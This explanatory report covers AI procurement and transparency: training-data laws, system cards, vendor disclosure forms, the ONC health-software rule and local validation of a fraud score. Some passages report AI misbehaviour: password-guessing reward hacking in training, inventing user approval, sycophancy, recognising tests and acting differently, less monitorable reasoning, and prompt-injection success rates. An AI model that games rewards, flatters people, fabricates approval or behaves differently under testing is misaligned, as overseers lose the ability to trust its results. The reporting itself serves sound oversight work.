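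The law would probably not cover the county's fraud score, because the score is a number rather than generated content and the public cannot use it. It would cover the language model behind the score if the developer also offered that model to the public in California. Government agencies can count as developers too, according to Goodwin's *California's AB 2013* (2025), so a Californian county that fine-tuned a chatbot for its residents might have to publish its own summary of training data.

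At the end of 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block California's training data law. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its complaint that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". The company argues that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, compels speech in violation of the First Amendment and is too vague to follow. It says even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect.

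California replies that the summaries are ordinary factual statements about a product, which help people compare systems and see where biases might come from. It adds that xAI has not identified a specific secret the law would force it to reveal. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. An appeals court heard the company's appeal on 18 November, and one of the judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, so the law remains in force and the constitutional questions are unresolved.

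Both sides are arguing about fuller disclosures than most companies have made. A statement that a model learned from "public internet data" contains almost nothing that a rival could copy or a buyer could act on. If the courts uphold the law without requiring more detail, it will do little to harm xAI or benefit the public.

### What full disclosure would buy

Suppose the county's vendor answered every question about its data. The most valuable answer might be a single percentage. Say that 1% of the honest households in the vendor's cases were self-employed, compared with 15% in the county. Suppose also that the score wrongly passes 80 for 1% of honest households that live on wages, but for 8% of honest self-employed households, whose income rises and falls from month to month. The overall rate of false alarms is the average of the two, weighted by how common each kind of household is:

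vendor's cases: 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 8% = 1.07%

county: 0.85 × 1% + 0.15 × 8% = 2.05%

The vendor could truthfully report flagging about 1% of honest households, and the county's rate would be twice that. The county would flag about 800 of its roughly 39,000 honest households, instead of the 420 or so that the vendor's figure implies. More than half of the 800 would be self-employed.

The county could not work this out from the vendor's 1% share alone, because it would also need to know that the score wrongly flags 8% of honest self-employed households. The vendor might not know that rate either. If its testing set contained 5,000 honest households, about 50 would be self-employed, and the score would wrongly flag around four of them. By chance it could easily flag one or eight instead, so the vendor's estimate for the group could be anywhere from 2% to 16%. Still, the head of the fraud unit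 could see from the share that the vendor's test provides very little evidence about self-employed people. The head could then have someone review their files before an investigation, and keep separate results for them.

Dates can be just as useful. If the state changed its rules on counting a lodger's rent in January and the vendor's cases end in December, the labels for families with lodgers follow the old rules. The date of the last case is enough for the county to suspect this. The vendor could disclose that date, a table of household types or a definition of fraud without revealing anything a competitor would want. Much of what an overseer needs is therefore less sensitive than the lists of sources that companies are fighting to protect. The public summaries contain little of this information, partly because they are meant for other readers. The EU's law, for example, specifically mentions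 copyright holders among the people the summary should help.

Data disclosure is much less useful for predicting what a model will do. For the program that told wolves from huskies by detecting snow, a list of data sources would not mention the snow. Someone who looked through the training photographs might notice it. But if every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, they could not tell whether the program had learned to detect snow or muzzle shape, because both rules would fit every photograph.

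A large language model leaves far more rules open, and its behaviour depends on much besides the sources. Developers filter the text, decide how much weight to give each source, and then train the model further on examples of good answers. Two developers could start with the same websites and produce models that rate the same caseworker's note differently. Even data that passes safety screening can make a model misaligned, as Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026).

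Even full access to the data would not remove this limit. A statistician with the vendor's case files could train a similar fraud score and study it, but the county could not realistically repeat the training of a large language model. The case files also contain private information about families in other counties, who never agreed to share it with this one. The county would do better to ask for counts, dates and definitions, and use them to decide which cases to test. For example, if the upstream developer's summary lists Spanish among the model's languages, the county still does not know whether the model can interpret a landlord's letter in Spanish about unpaid rent. It could find out by testing the model on fifty such letters.

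## What vendors can disclose about training and behaviour

Because training data alone do not determine how a model behaves, a buyer also needs to know what the developer trained the model to do and how well the model does it. Vendors can report much of this, but they often leave things out. Kuehnert and colleagues cite interviews with people who write AI documentation, which found that some gaps result from technical limits and others from worries about rivals, lawsuits and reputation. A buyer with enough bargaining power may get a vendor to disclose information it would rather withhold, but no contract can make a vendor disclose what nobody at the company knows.

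### How developers train a model to behave

The county's vendor could describe in a few lines how it trained its fraud score. It adjusted the weights to bring each score closer to what investigators had found. It may also have set the program to treat a missed fraud as five times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio strongly affects how many honest families the score flags, and the vendor can state it exactly because one of its engineers chose it.

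A language model goes through more stages. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next word of a text. The result can continue almost any document but has no particular tendency to be helpful, so the developer fine-tunes it on examples of good answers. Then people read pairs of answers to the same question and choose the better one. From their choices, the developer trains a second model that gives each answer a number, its reward r, so that

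P(people prefer answer A to answer B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ is the same squeezing function as in the fraud score. If A has a reward of 2 and B has a reward of 1, the formula predicts that 73% of people would choose A. The developer then trains the language model to write answers with high rewards. Safety training uses similar methods to teach the model what to refuse and how to respond to someone in distress. Many developers also have the model practise simulated jobs, such as repairing a program, and reward it when an automatic grader accepts the result.

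A developer could disclose who compared the model's answers, what instructions those people followed, which tasks were used in training and how much weight each reward carried. A developer that publishes none of this has normally chosen not to. It has a better reason for not answering when a buyer asks which part of the training produced a particular behaviour, because even the designers of a large model can explain only parts of how it works.

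### What a buyer can take from a system card

A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a new model and that describes the model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has more than 200 pages. Both names refer to the same weights, but Fable has extra safeguards and is on general sale, while Mythos is for organisations that Anthropic has vetted.

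Anthropic describes the model's training in little more than a page. The model learned from public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. Anthropic then trained it to follow the values in a published "constitution". Paid workers helped by choosing between answers and trying to provoke bad ones. *Behold Mythos!*, an article about the previous version, lists that version's size, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed. Anthropic released a newer version, Fable 5.2, in November. Mowshowitz (2026) reviews its card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and heads the part on training "The Usual Model Training Summary".

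Anthropic is much more open about training that went wrong. In some of Fable 5.1's training tasks, the computer showed a login screen and the model had no password. Guessing common passwords earned it more reward. Anthropic noticed this by reading transcripts early in the training run, then tested its models on other tasks with a login screen. Every production Claude model it tested looked for credentials in every attempt. An audit found that about half of the training environments for computer use rewarded cheating or left room for it, and Anthropic removed them from future runs. It had missed the problem partly because it had checked new environments with older models that were not capable enough to find the loopholes. Buyers who know about this behaviour can, for instance, limit which accounts the model can reach.

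The card is less useful for other questions that the county or its vendor might ask.

| Question | What Anthropic reports | What is missing, and why |
|---|---|---|
| What did Anthropic train the model to do? | To follow a published constitution | Details of the methods, which Anthropic knows but does not publish |
| How often does it help with a harmful request? | 94.67% of its responses were harmless, in a test of single requests across 16 policy areas and seven languages | Results for Spanish, which was not one of the seven; Anthropic could run this test |
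| What failures have people seen in use? | Several kinds of rule-breaking, such as inventing a user's approval, each in fewer than 0.01% of the internal completions it monitored | Two incidents that outside partners would have to let Anthropic describe, and behaviour too rare for any feasible number of tests to characterise |
| How well does it rate a caseworker's notes? | Nothing | Anthropic cannot know, because this depends on the vendor's instructions and the county's files |

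Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. It also gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, access to many of its internal discussions and asked it to check a draft of the alignment section, which covers whether the new model behaves as intended. The review described the draft as accurate but listed some omissions, including the two partner incidents. A vendor's own model is not an independent auditor, and Anthropic had told it that competitively sensitive information should be left out. But an outsider without access to those discussions could not have found the omissions.

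Buyers also need to check whether a result applies to the product they are buying. When Fable's safeguards block a request, another Claude model may answer instead. Anthropic found that this combination behaved slightly worse than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the substitute model answered some requests that Mythos would have refused.

### "90% accurate in internal testing"

Suppose a rival company offers the county a fraud score that is "90% accurate in internal testing". To interpret that figure, the county would need to know the dataset the company used, the metric, a baseline for comparison and the population the cases came from.

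The metric is accuracy, the share of cases the score classifies correctly. About 1,000 of the county's 40,000 households commit fraud, so a program that labelled every household honest would be 97.5% accurate without finding a single fraud. 90% looks poor by comparison, but the rival's score might still be useful, because accuracy treats a missed fraud and a false alarm as equally bad. The county would do better to ask how many frauds the score catches, how many honest families it flags, and how both figures compare with the way investigators choose files now.

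The population matters because fraud is rare. Say the company tested its score on equal numbers of fraudulent and honest households. It flagged 90% of the frauds and 10% of the honest households, so nine out of ten flags were correct. In general, the share of flags that are correct is

sp / (sp + a(1 − p))

where s is the share of frauds that the score flags, a is the share of honest households that it flags, and p is the share of all households that commit fraud. In the company's test p was 50%, but in the county it is 2.5%, which brings the result down from 90% to about 19%. The county's six investigators would get 4,800 files to open, and 3,900 of them would belong to honest families. The score would still be 90% accurate.

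The average can also hide a group for which the score is much less accurate. If one file in 20 is mainly in Spanish, a score that is correct for 52% of those files and 92% of the rest is 90% accurate overall. A company can report error rates by group if its records identify the groups and include enough cases from each.

A company that got 45 out of 50 cases right could report "90%", but with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%. With 5,000 cases, the range would be about 89% to 91%. An "internal" dataset is one where the company chose the cases. It may also have tried 20 versions of the score on them and reported the best, in which case part of the 90% is luck.

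A more useful claim would be: "We tested the score on 4,000 closed cases from three counties, all from 2025 and none used in training. It flagged 70% of the confirmed frauds and 3% of the other households. The counties' existing rules flagged 50% and 4%." A vendor can write this without revealing how its model works, so the county should question a vendor that has run such a test and will not share the numbers.

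Large developers often come closer to this standard. Anthropic (2026) summarises a test of political even-handedness on its Transparency Hub website. The dataset is 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with each pair asking for the same thing from opposing political viewpoints. The metric is how often the model answers both requests with similar depth and quality, as judged by another Claude model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 97.9%, against a baseline of 86.2% for Sonnet 5. But the population is test requests, such as a pair about healthcare from Democratic and Republican points of view, and the result may not carry over to residents' property tax questions to a county chatbot. Anthropic warns that its scores for misleading behaviour, from a different test, are most useful for comparing models with each other.

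Whether a model has improved can depend on the metric. On factual questions, Sonnet 5.5 gave more right answers than Sonnet 5 but also slightly more wrong ones, because it declined fewer questions. A quiz team would prefer the new model, but a benefits office whose clients act on the answers might prefer the old one.

### What the vendor does not know

A careful vendor may still be wrong about its own model, partly because test questions can overlap with training data. No company in the 2025 Transparency Index adequately disclosed this overlap. Developers can search for exact copies of a question but will probably miss some translations and paraphrases. They can also lose track of what they trained on. In November 2025, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 carried a correction about ARC-AGI-1, a set of reasoning puzzles. Anthropic had written that it trained the model only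 on the public training puzzles, but it had also used the public test puzzles. It replaced a chart of scores on the public test with scores on puzzles it had not trained on. The county's vendor could make the same kind of mistake by training on one closed case from a household and testing on another from the same household.

#### The buyer's own instructions

Behaviour also depends on what the buyer does with the model. In one test of Fable 5.1, a simulated user talked about suicide or self-harm over several messages. Anthropic ran the test with the same weights in two settings. Through the API, which other companies use to build products, and without further instructions, the model responded appropriately throughout in 60% of conversations. On Anthropic's own site, claude.ai, which adds standing instructions called a system prompt, the figure was 94%. The margins of error were wide, at 14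 and 7 percentage points respectively, but the two ranges do not overlap.

A company that builds a helpline on the API has to write its own instructions, so neither figure applies to its product. Anthropic encourages such companies to add comparable safeguards, but it cannot test every customer's instructions, and some may make the model worse. Mythos 5.1, for instance, was more willing than other recent Claude models to assert something it knew to be false when the system prompt instructed it to and the harm seemed low. A vendor can test its own product in a typical setting, but the county has to test it with its own files and routines.

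#### Models that recognise a test

Models newer than Claude Opus 4.6 also show signs of recognising tests. In the card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reports that in 43% of the transcripts from its behavioural audit, an AI judge using readings of the model's internal workings connected awareness of being tested with a concrete choice the model made. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. On the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the card has little or nothing on how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The criticism seems fair, because Anthropic could run experiments to estimate the effect.

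A small outside experiment suggests that a model's behaviour can change substantially when it is told that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt included a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one task, chosen because it was likely to show a change, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. But if recognising a test had the same effect as the added line, and a model that took the shortcut 34% of the time in ordinary use recognised half the tests, a tester would measure a rate of about 20%.

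OpenAI acknowledges in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, limits what alignment tests can establish. Vendors cannot rule this problem out by testing more, because models may recognise the extra tests too.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text has given developers some help in monitoring them. It might include a plan to cheat, or a remark that a task looks like a test. But it is becoming less dependable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some are weakening faster than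 AISI's researchers expected. If a vendor offers a buyer the model's written reasoning as an explanation, it is therefore weaker evidence than it would have been a year or two ago.

#### Silences passed down the chain

The county's vendor inherits all these gaps from the upstream developer and cannot fill them, however willing it is to answer questions.

A developer may even hide a limit on the product. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it restricted the model's help with building competing language models. The system card said users would not be able to see these restrictions at work, according to a passage quoted in Hacker News' *System Card* discussion. A company whose product touched on that kind of work could have seen its results get worse without being able to find out why. Anthropic changed course within two days, and the changelog in its *claude fable 5* describes a replacement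 in which an Opus model takes over such requests. The county's vendor would have had no way to detect a similar hidden restriction on work involving benefit fraud.

### Changes after the purchase

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Users complained, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

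In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI explained how it had come to release a sycophantic model. Among other changes, it had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. People sometimes approve of answers that flatter them, and OpenAI believed that the new reward had weakened the main one, which had kept flattery in check. The model did well in standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, and it released the model.

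OpenAI could have told customers more. It did not announce the update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes contained too little information. It could not have warned customers about the flattery, because it had not recognised the problem, but mentioning the new reward would have given an alert customer something to test. The most useful notice would therefore describe the developer's changes as well as their expected effects, and arrive early enough for buyers to try the new version on their own cases.

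Version pinning gives buyers more control by letting them request an exact version of a model and keep receiving it after newer ones come out. A company that had pinned an earlier version of GPT-4o would have avoided the April update and could have tested the new version before switching. The county's contract would have to require the vendor to pin the version.

Pinning has several limits:

- Developers eventually retire old versions. Anthropic brought out Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 between June and November 2026, and no company is likely to run every past model indefinitely.
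- The safeguards around a model can change while the weights stay the same. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page includes an announcement of new biology safeguards for Fable 5 that block fewer harmless requests.
- Access can end suddenly. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after its card came out, following a US export-control directive, as Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* records. It later restored access, but a county that depended on the model would have needed another way to choose files in the meantime.
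- A pinned model keeps its faults. Attackers can hide instructions in a document, such as a landlord's letter with invisible text telling the model to rate a tenant as suspicious. On a benchmark of such attacks, Anthropic reports that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 83.2% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.1% of the time against its successor, Haiku 5.5.

Moving to a new version takes work, because instructions that suited the old model may not suit the new one. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, lists instructions written for earlier models as something to look out for. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes advice that older instructions are often too prescriptive for Fable 5 and that developers should consider changing or removing them. The county's vendor would then be changing the model and its own instructions at once, and its old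 test results would no longer apply to either.

The contract should also define what counts as a change, because the law often leaves this open. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that the EU's code of practice for the most powerful general models requires a new assessment when a model's capabilities change materially, but lets the developer decide what is material. California's law on frontier AI does not define which changes require an updated disclosure between regular reports. The county could ask the vendor to report any change to the model version, the vendor's instructions or the threshold for a high score. It should also keep dated copies of the documents it relied on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 had a list of corrections, most of them minor, two days after publication.

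Neither notice nor pinning prevents drift, in which the cases change while the model stays the same. Suppose the county had bought the rival's score, and a new rule requiring employers to report wages directly then cut fraud by half, from 2.5% of households to 1.25%. The score would still flag 90% of frauds and 10% of honest households, but the share of its flags that were correct would fall from about 19% to about 10%, by the same formula as before. The company would see on its own servers only that the score was flagging slightly fewer households. The county would see the drop from its investigators' results, and would have to send those results to the company if it wanted the score adjusted.

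## What vendors write when buyers ask

The county's vendor could write down when its training cases end, what it counted as fraud and how many frauds its score catches. Some evidence now exists on whether vendors provide such information when a government asks. US state and local governments formed the GovAI Coalition in 2023, and it has more than 600 public bodies as members. The coalition created a form for vendors called the AI FactSheet, with 23 free-text questions on topics such as a system's purpose, training data, performance and governance. Vendors must complete one to join the coalition, which lists completed sheets in a registry where governments can look for products.

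### Thirty-nine completed sheets

In April 2026, Kuehnert and colleagues published a study of 39 sheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025. They also interviewed nine people who work for vendors and ten who work for public agencies. Two of the researchers scored the sheets separately and settled disagreements by discussion. They used a scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit, on which 1 means little or no relevant information on a topic, 2 means partial information and 3 means specific information.

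The sheets did best on intended use, where 16 of the 39 got a 3. A buyer could often learn, for example, that a tool was for processing building permits or detecting urban blight.

On training data, 22 sheets scored 1, 10 scored 2 and 7 scored 3. For each score, the table pairs a real answer with one the county's vendor might give.

| Score | A vendor's real answer, in brief | A similar answer about the fraud score |
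|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company collected its data legally, "with proprietary methods" | "We trained our model on a large, high-quality dataset" |
| 2 | Web pages that its government customers had already published | "Closed cases from other counties" |
| 3 | A random sample of text from free, non-business accounts, with identifying details removed | "Every case that three named counties closed between 2021 and 2025" |

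Even the best of these answers leaves out who the data represent, so the county would still have to ask how many of the households were self-employed.

The sheets were worse on performance. The researchers found no results in 21 of them, although 18 of those mentioned a metric. No sheet got a 3, which would have required the vendor to explain how it tested the system, what it found, who ran the tests and when it repeats them. One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test. Another was more candid, giving its chatbot's precision as 79.5% and its target as 90%, but it did not explain its method either. No vendor reported results on a public dataset, so an outsider could not repeat their tests.

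Some vendors answered the question about performance by citing a business benefit, such as a 70–90% cut in the time it takes to write a report. An agency may well want to know this, but reports written faster could also contain more mistakes.

Another vendor wrote that it manages algorithmic bias through mandatory human review. If the reviewer works for the buyer, this is circular, because the head of the fraud unit would need the vendor to explain where the score is biased, while the vendor would be relying on the head to catch the bias.

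### Why vendors write so little

Vendors told the researchers that they worry about public-records laws, which let anyone request government documents. One said that an answer could reach a competitor. Another would not describe its methods because "that's our edge".

These worries justify some omissions better than others. A rival could copy the instructions a vendor gives its language model, but it could do no more with a poor test result than show it to customers, who have good reason to want it.

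Many vendors also said they could not get the information because they had built their product on an upstream developer's model and did not know what was in its training data. Several participants suggested that the form offer standard options for the most common models. This would save time, and buyers would at least learn that an upstream developer exists. But a vendor needs only black-box access to test its own product, so dependence on another company's model does not explain a missing test result.

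Vendors also, understandably, treat the sheet as an advertisement, since it may be the first thing a potential customer reads about them. One wrote that its product could "revolutionize government operations". Buyers sometimes encourage this. A city finance specialist said they did not care about the programming, only about how the AI solved the problem.

Economists have a standard argument that competition should lead vendors to disclose the information anyway. Suppose five vendors sell fraud scores that catch 80%, 70%, 60%, 50% and 40% of frauds, and none of them publishes its figure. A buyer can only assume that each score catches the average, 60%. The best vendor therefore gains by publishing. The average for the other four is then 55%, so the vendor at 70% gains by publishing too, and so on until only the worst vendor has not published.

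Most of the vendors in the study supported more rigorous evaluation, often because it would distinguish good products. But the economists' argument holds only if buyers treat silence as a bad sign and can trust the figures vendors publish. A vendor with a poor score can cite public-records laws as its reason for not disclosing it, or write only "high accuracy". A vendor that reports 79.5% accuracy may lose the sale to one that reports 90% on a test it does not describe.

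### Using the sheet to start a conversation

Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the sheets do not work as evaluations but can help a government and a vendor start talking. A city privacy specialist recalled a vendor that answered as well as it could because it trusted the city not to use the form as a trap. A vague answer can also prompt a better question. Asked about poor operating conditions, one vendor replied that outcomes depend entirely on the use case. The county could then describe its own use case and ask again.

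The researchers advise the coalition not to certify products based on the sheets alone. They suggest that governments also use audits, pilots and tests, and tell each other about their experiences with vendors.

The researchers' negative conclusion has stronger support than their positive one. Anyone can read a sheet and see that it contains no test results. The evidence that sheets lead to useful conversations comes mostly from what participants said, since the researchers did not follow purchases to see whether further questions brought better answers. The researchers also volunteered in the coalition and worked with its leaders, which gave them unusual access but may have made them more hopeful about the form.

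The sample is small. If it were a random sample of all the sheets vendors have written, the true share with a 1 for training data could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 71%. But these vendors chose to take part in a disclosure scheme, so those that stayed out may well disclose less. On the other hand, a vendor may have taken less trouble over a form it filled in to join the coalition than it would for a customer about to sign a contract. The interviews cover only companies with 200 employees or fewer, and large vendors may have other reasons for saying little.

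The scale was not designed for this form, and the researchers had to judge which questions matched which topics. It also measures how much a vendor disclosed, not whether the answers were true, so a vendor that invented a detailed evaluation could have scored a 3. The coalition's own reviewers mainly check that a sheet is complete.

### Thirty-one attributes for health software

If vendors write little voluntarily, a government could require them to write more. Kuehnert and colleagues suspect that mandatory schemes with open-ended questions would have many of the same problems. A US rule for hospital software used a more specific list.

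Hospitals keep patients' notes, test results and prescriptions in electronic health records. The software often includes predictive tools, such as an alert for sepsis or a score for a patient's risk of readmission. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department (HHS), runs a certification programme for this software. The programme is voluntary for developers, but hospitals rely on certified software to participate in some Medicare programmes. Nearly all US hospitals outside the federal system use certified software, according to the California Department of Justice (2026).

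Since January 2025, developers of certified software have had to supply 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they provide. These cover who built and paid for the tool, who it is for, its known risks, its training data, how the developer tested it and how well it performed. The law firm Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes the rule's broad definition of a predictive tool, which covers any technology that supports decisions by learning relationships from training data and using them to predict, classify, recommend, evaluate or analyse.

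Developers also had to manage the risks of these tools and publish information about how they did so. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), they had to post this information at a link anyone could open and review it every year.

It is harder for vendors to be evasive when buyers give them a specific list of items to address. A vendor can answer "How is your system's performance?" with a paragraph about saving time, but if the item is "external validation", a reader can see whether the vendor has named a test.

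The list had a gap where several companies were involved. ONC had proposed that software should clearly indicate when another party's attributes were unavailable, but left this out of the final version, according to Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2*. A hospital that added another company's tool to its record system might find no information about the tool and not be told that it was missing.

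Legal requirements alone do not guarantee good answers. Most large developers ignored the EU's rule on training summaries for its first year, and companies answered California's AB 2013 in very general terms. Comparing the source attributes with the FactSheet would require knowing how many of the 31 items vendors filled in and how specific their answers were. Neither California's comments on the rule nor the passages they quote from ONC include such a count.

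### Why ONC is removing the duty

In December 2025, less than a year after the requirement took effect, HHS proposed to end it. The proposal would have removed 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria. The final rule, HTI-5, cuts only 14, according to Vaidya's *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026), but it still ends the duty to supply source attributes. ONC released the rule on 26 October 2026, and the duty ends on 28 December.

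ONC says in its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), that it wants to reduce the burden on developers so that they have more time for what hospitals and doctors need. It also expects more companies to compete if certification is easier to get. Its stated reasons for removing the attributes in particular are more open to dispute.

#### Who reads the attributes

In the proposal, ONC argued that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the attributes. It also said there was no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had looked at, recorded or changed one.

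A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some pointed out that the real readers of the disclosures are the teams who govern, buy and check the safety of a hospital's software. Michael Craige, a company founder, likewise argues in The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* that hospitals needed a standard set of disclosures to compare vendors and audit the tools they had installed.

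The original rule supports this reading. Under ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), the software must let "a limited set of identified users" activate a predictive tool, and HIMSS describes a similarly limited group who could revise the attributes. A committee that reads the attributes before switching on an alert can protect patients on every ward, even if no nurse opens them. Low use at the bedside is therefore weak evidence that the attributes were not useful.

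But ONC's claim also covered administrators, and its critics have not shown that these teams read the attributes. California replies that health providers told its investigators they value clear information from vendors. It also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies. About 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. This is evidence of demand, but people can want information without ever reading it, and the coalition's members probably care about transparency more than most.

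ONC's evidence is weak as well. Hospitals have little reason to publish records of who opened a page in their software, and researchers had less than a year to study the question before the proposal. These facts also weaken ONC's complaint that no published research showed the attributes had helped hospitals evaluate AI. A survey of hospital committees, or usage records from a few developers, would have been much better evidence for either side.

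#### Who bears the cost

HHS estimates that the whole rule will save $1.55 billion. The rule also removes many requirements unrelated to AI, so this figure does not show what the attributes cost.

Some of the savings will also become costs for hospitals. Suppose a developer needs 100 hours to document a tool that 500 hospitals use. If each hospital instead spends ten hours writing its own questions and pursuing answers, together they spend 5,000 hours, and the developer still has to reply. Hospitals cannot always skip this work. As California notes, a federal anti-discrimination rule requires health providers to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision tools use factors such as race, sex, age or disability.

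ONC also reported that certified developers found it unacceptable that other companies selling similar AI did not have the same duty. The complaint is fair, but extending the duty to those companies would address it equally well, though that might require a different regulator. Another of ONC's reasons was that algorithm safety is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the anti-discrimination rule. But as Craige and Nonalgorithmic point out, many predictive tools in health records fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices.

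The EHR Association (2026), which represents companies that make health record software, welcomed the final rule and was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations. Its statement does not mention the attributes. Developers have an interest in fewer requirements, but a good developer also loses the common list as a way to show that its tool is better documented than a rival's.

Hospitals can still use the list. Nonalgorithmic advises them to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and require new answers with every model update. A large hospital group may have the bargaining power to insist on this, but a small rural hospital will be in much the same position as the cities that use the FactSheet.

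### Answers not given, not checkable and not read

Disclosure can fail because the vendor does not answer, the buyer cannot check the answer, or nobody reads it, and these failures have different remedies.

A law or a determined buyer can often get a missing answer from a vendor, as long as the vendor knows it or can find out. The county could refuse to consider any fraud score that comes without test results. It would do best to ask for specific facts, because the FactSheet's open-ended questions made it easy for vendors to reply without answering.

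Demanding more answers makes things worse when nobody reads them. The county could instead give one person the time to read them and the authority to stop a purchase. Vendors and agencies told Kuehnert and colleagues that agencies may lack the expertise to interpret detailed disclosures, so that person might need outside help. Craige suggests that developers publish the attributes in a form computers can read, with a record of each version. A hospital's software could then alert the safety team when a vendor changed a tool's intended use, without anyone rereading all 31 items.

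ONC responded to unread answers by no longer requiring developers to write them. This saves developers work, but any committee that did read the answers loses them.

A single answer from a vendor can matter a great deal if the right person reads it. California cites a 2019 study in *Science* of an algorithm that US hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm used the cost of patients' past care to measure how ill they were. Because Black patients often had less access to care, less was spent on them, and the algorithm underestimated their needs. A vendor could have disclosed this in a few words, such as "predicts cost, not illness", and a doctor on the buying committee might have seen the problem at once.

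The committee could have believed that answer without checking it, because a vendor has little reason to invent a weakness in its own product. The same is true when a vendor admits it has never tested its score on self-employed people. Answers that help to sell the product need more evidence, which a longer form or a legal duty to complete it does not provide. In an inquiry that California began in 2022, many hospitals reported that they relied on the vendor's own assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased. Penalties for false statements may deter some vendors. Texas, for example, reached a settlement in 2024 with a health AI company over claims about its products. But a vendor can sincerely report that its score detects 70% of frauds and be wrong about this county. The county can find this out only by testing the score on its own cases or having someone else do so.

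## Testing a system without seeing inside it

Local validation means measuring a purchased system's accuracy on the deployer's own cases. The deployer runs the system on those cases and compares its outputs with what turned out to be true, so black-box access is enough. A county that validates well can learn when to rely on its fraud score even if the vendor gives vague answers. Hospitals have published much more about such tests than local governments have, and a sepsis warning system is one of the products they have studied most closely.

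### Running the test

The county would start with closed files, because it knows how those cases ended. The model should score each file as it stood on the day an investigator would have had to decide whether to investigate. If the file included a note that a clerk added later, such as "referred to fraud unit", the model could get the case right from the note alone. Closed files also come mostly from households that someone already suspected, so the county can learn little from them about ordinary households.

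The next step is to run the score silently. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines this as testing a system on new cases, in the place where people will use it, without affecting anyone's care. For three months, say, the vendor's system would score every file and store the result, while investigators went on choosing files as before. The county would then compare the scores with what the investigators found. It would also have to open a sample of the high-scoring files that nobody had chosen, to learn whether the score was right about them.

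Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, describe a test of this kind at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the north-eastern United States. From March to August 2024, the model scored every adult patient every 15 minutes, and clinicians never saw the results. The researchers wrote a program to identify from the records which patients had developed sepsis, and checked it by reading 35 records chosen at random. They measured the model's accuracy over 198,494 visits, by sex, race, type of hospital and type of ward. They also plotted accuracy week by week and found no sign of drift.

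In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the same product silently at three hospitals around Boston and found that its false alarm rate varied sharply with age. It wrongly flagged 12% of stays in which the patient did not develop sepsis, but the rate was below 1% for patients under 34 and 32% for those over 69. Older patients accounted for a quarter of the stays and about 60% of the false alarms, so staff on a ward for the elderly would see false alarms far more often than staff on a maternity ward.

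Before it starts using the score, the county should decide what result would make it stop. Suppose investigators confirm fraud in 60% of high-scoring files, and the county decides to switch the score off if the monthly figure drops below 50%. With about 170 such files a month, chance alone would trigger the rule roughly once in 20 years. A smaller county with 40 files a month would trigger it by chance about once a year, so it should judge the score on several months of results at a time.

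The county also needs to repeat the test after each update. It could keep a few hundred closed files, run them through the old and new versions, and review every file whose score changed a lot. The vendor should not see how those cases ended, because it could then train the system on them.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

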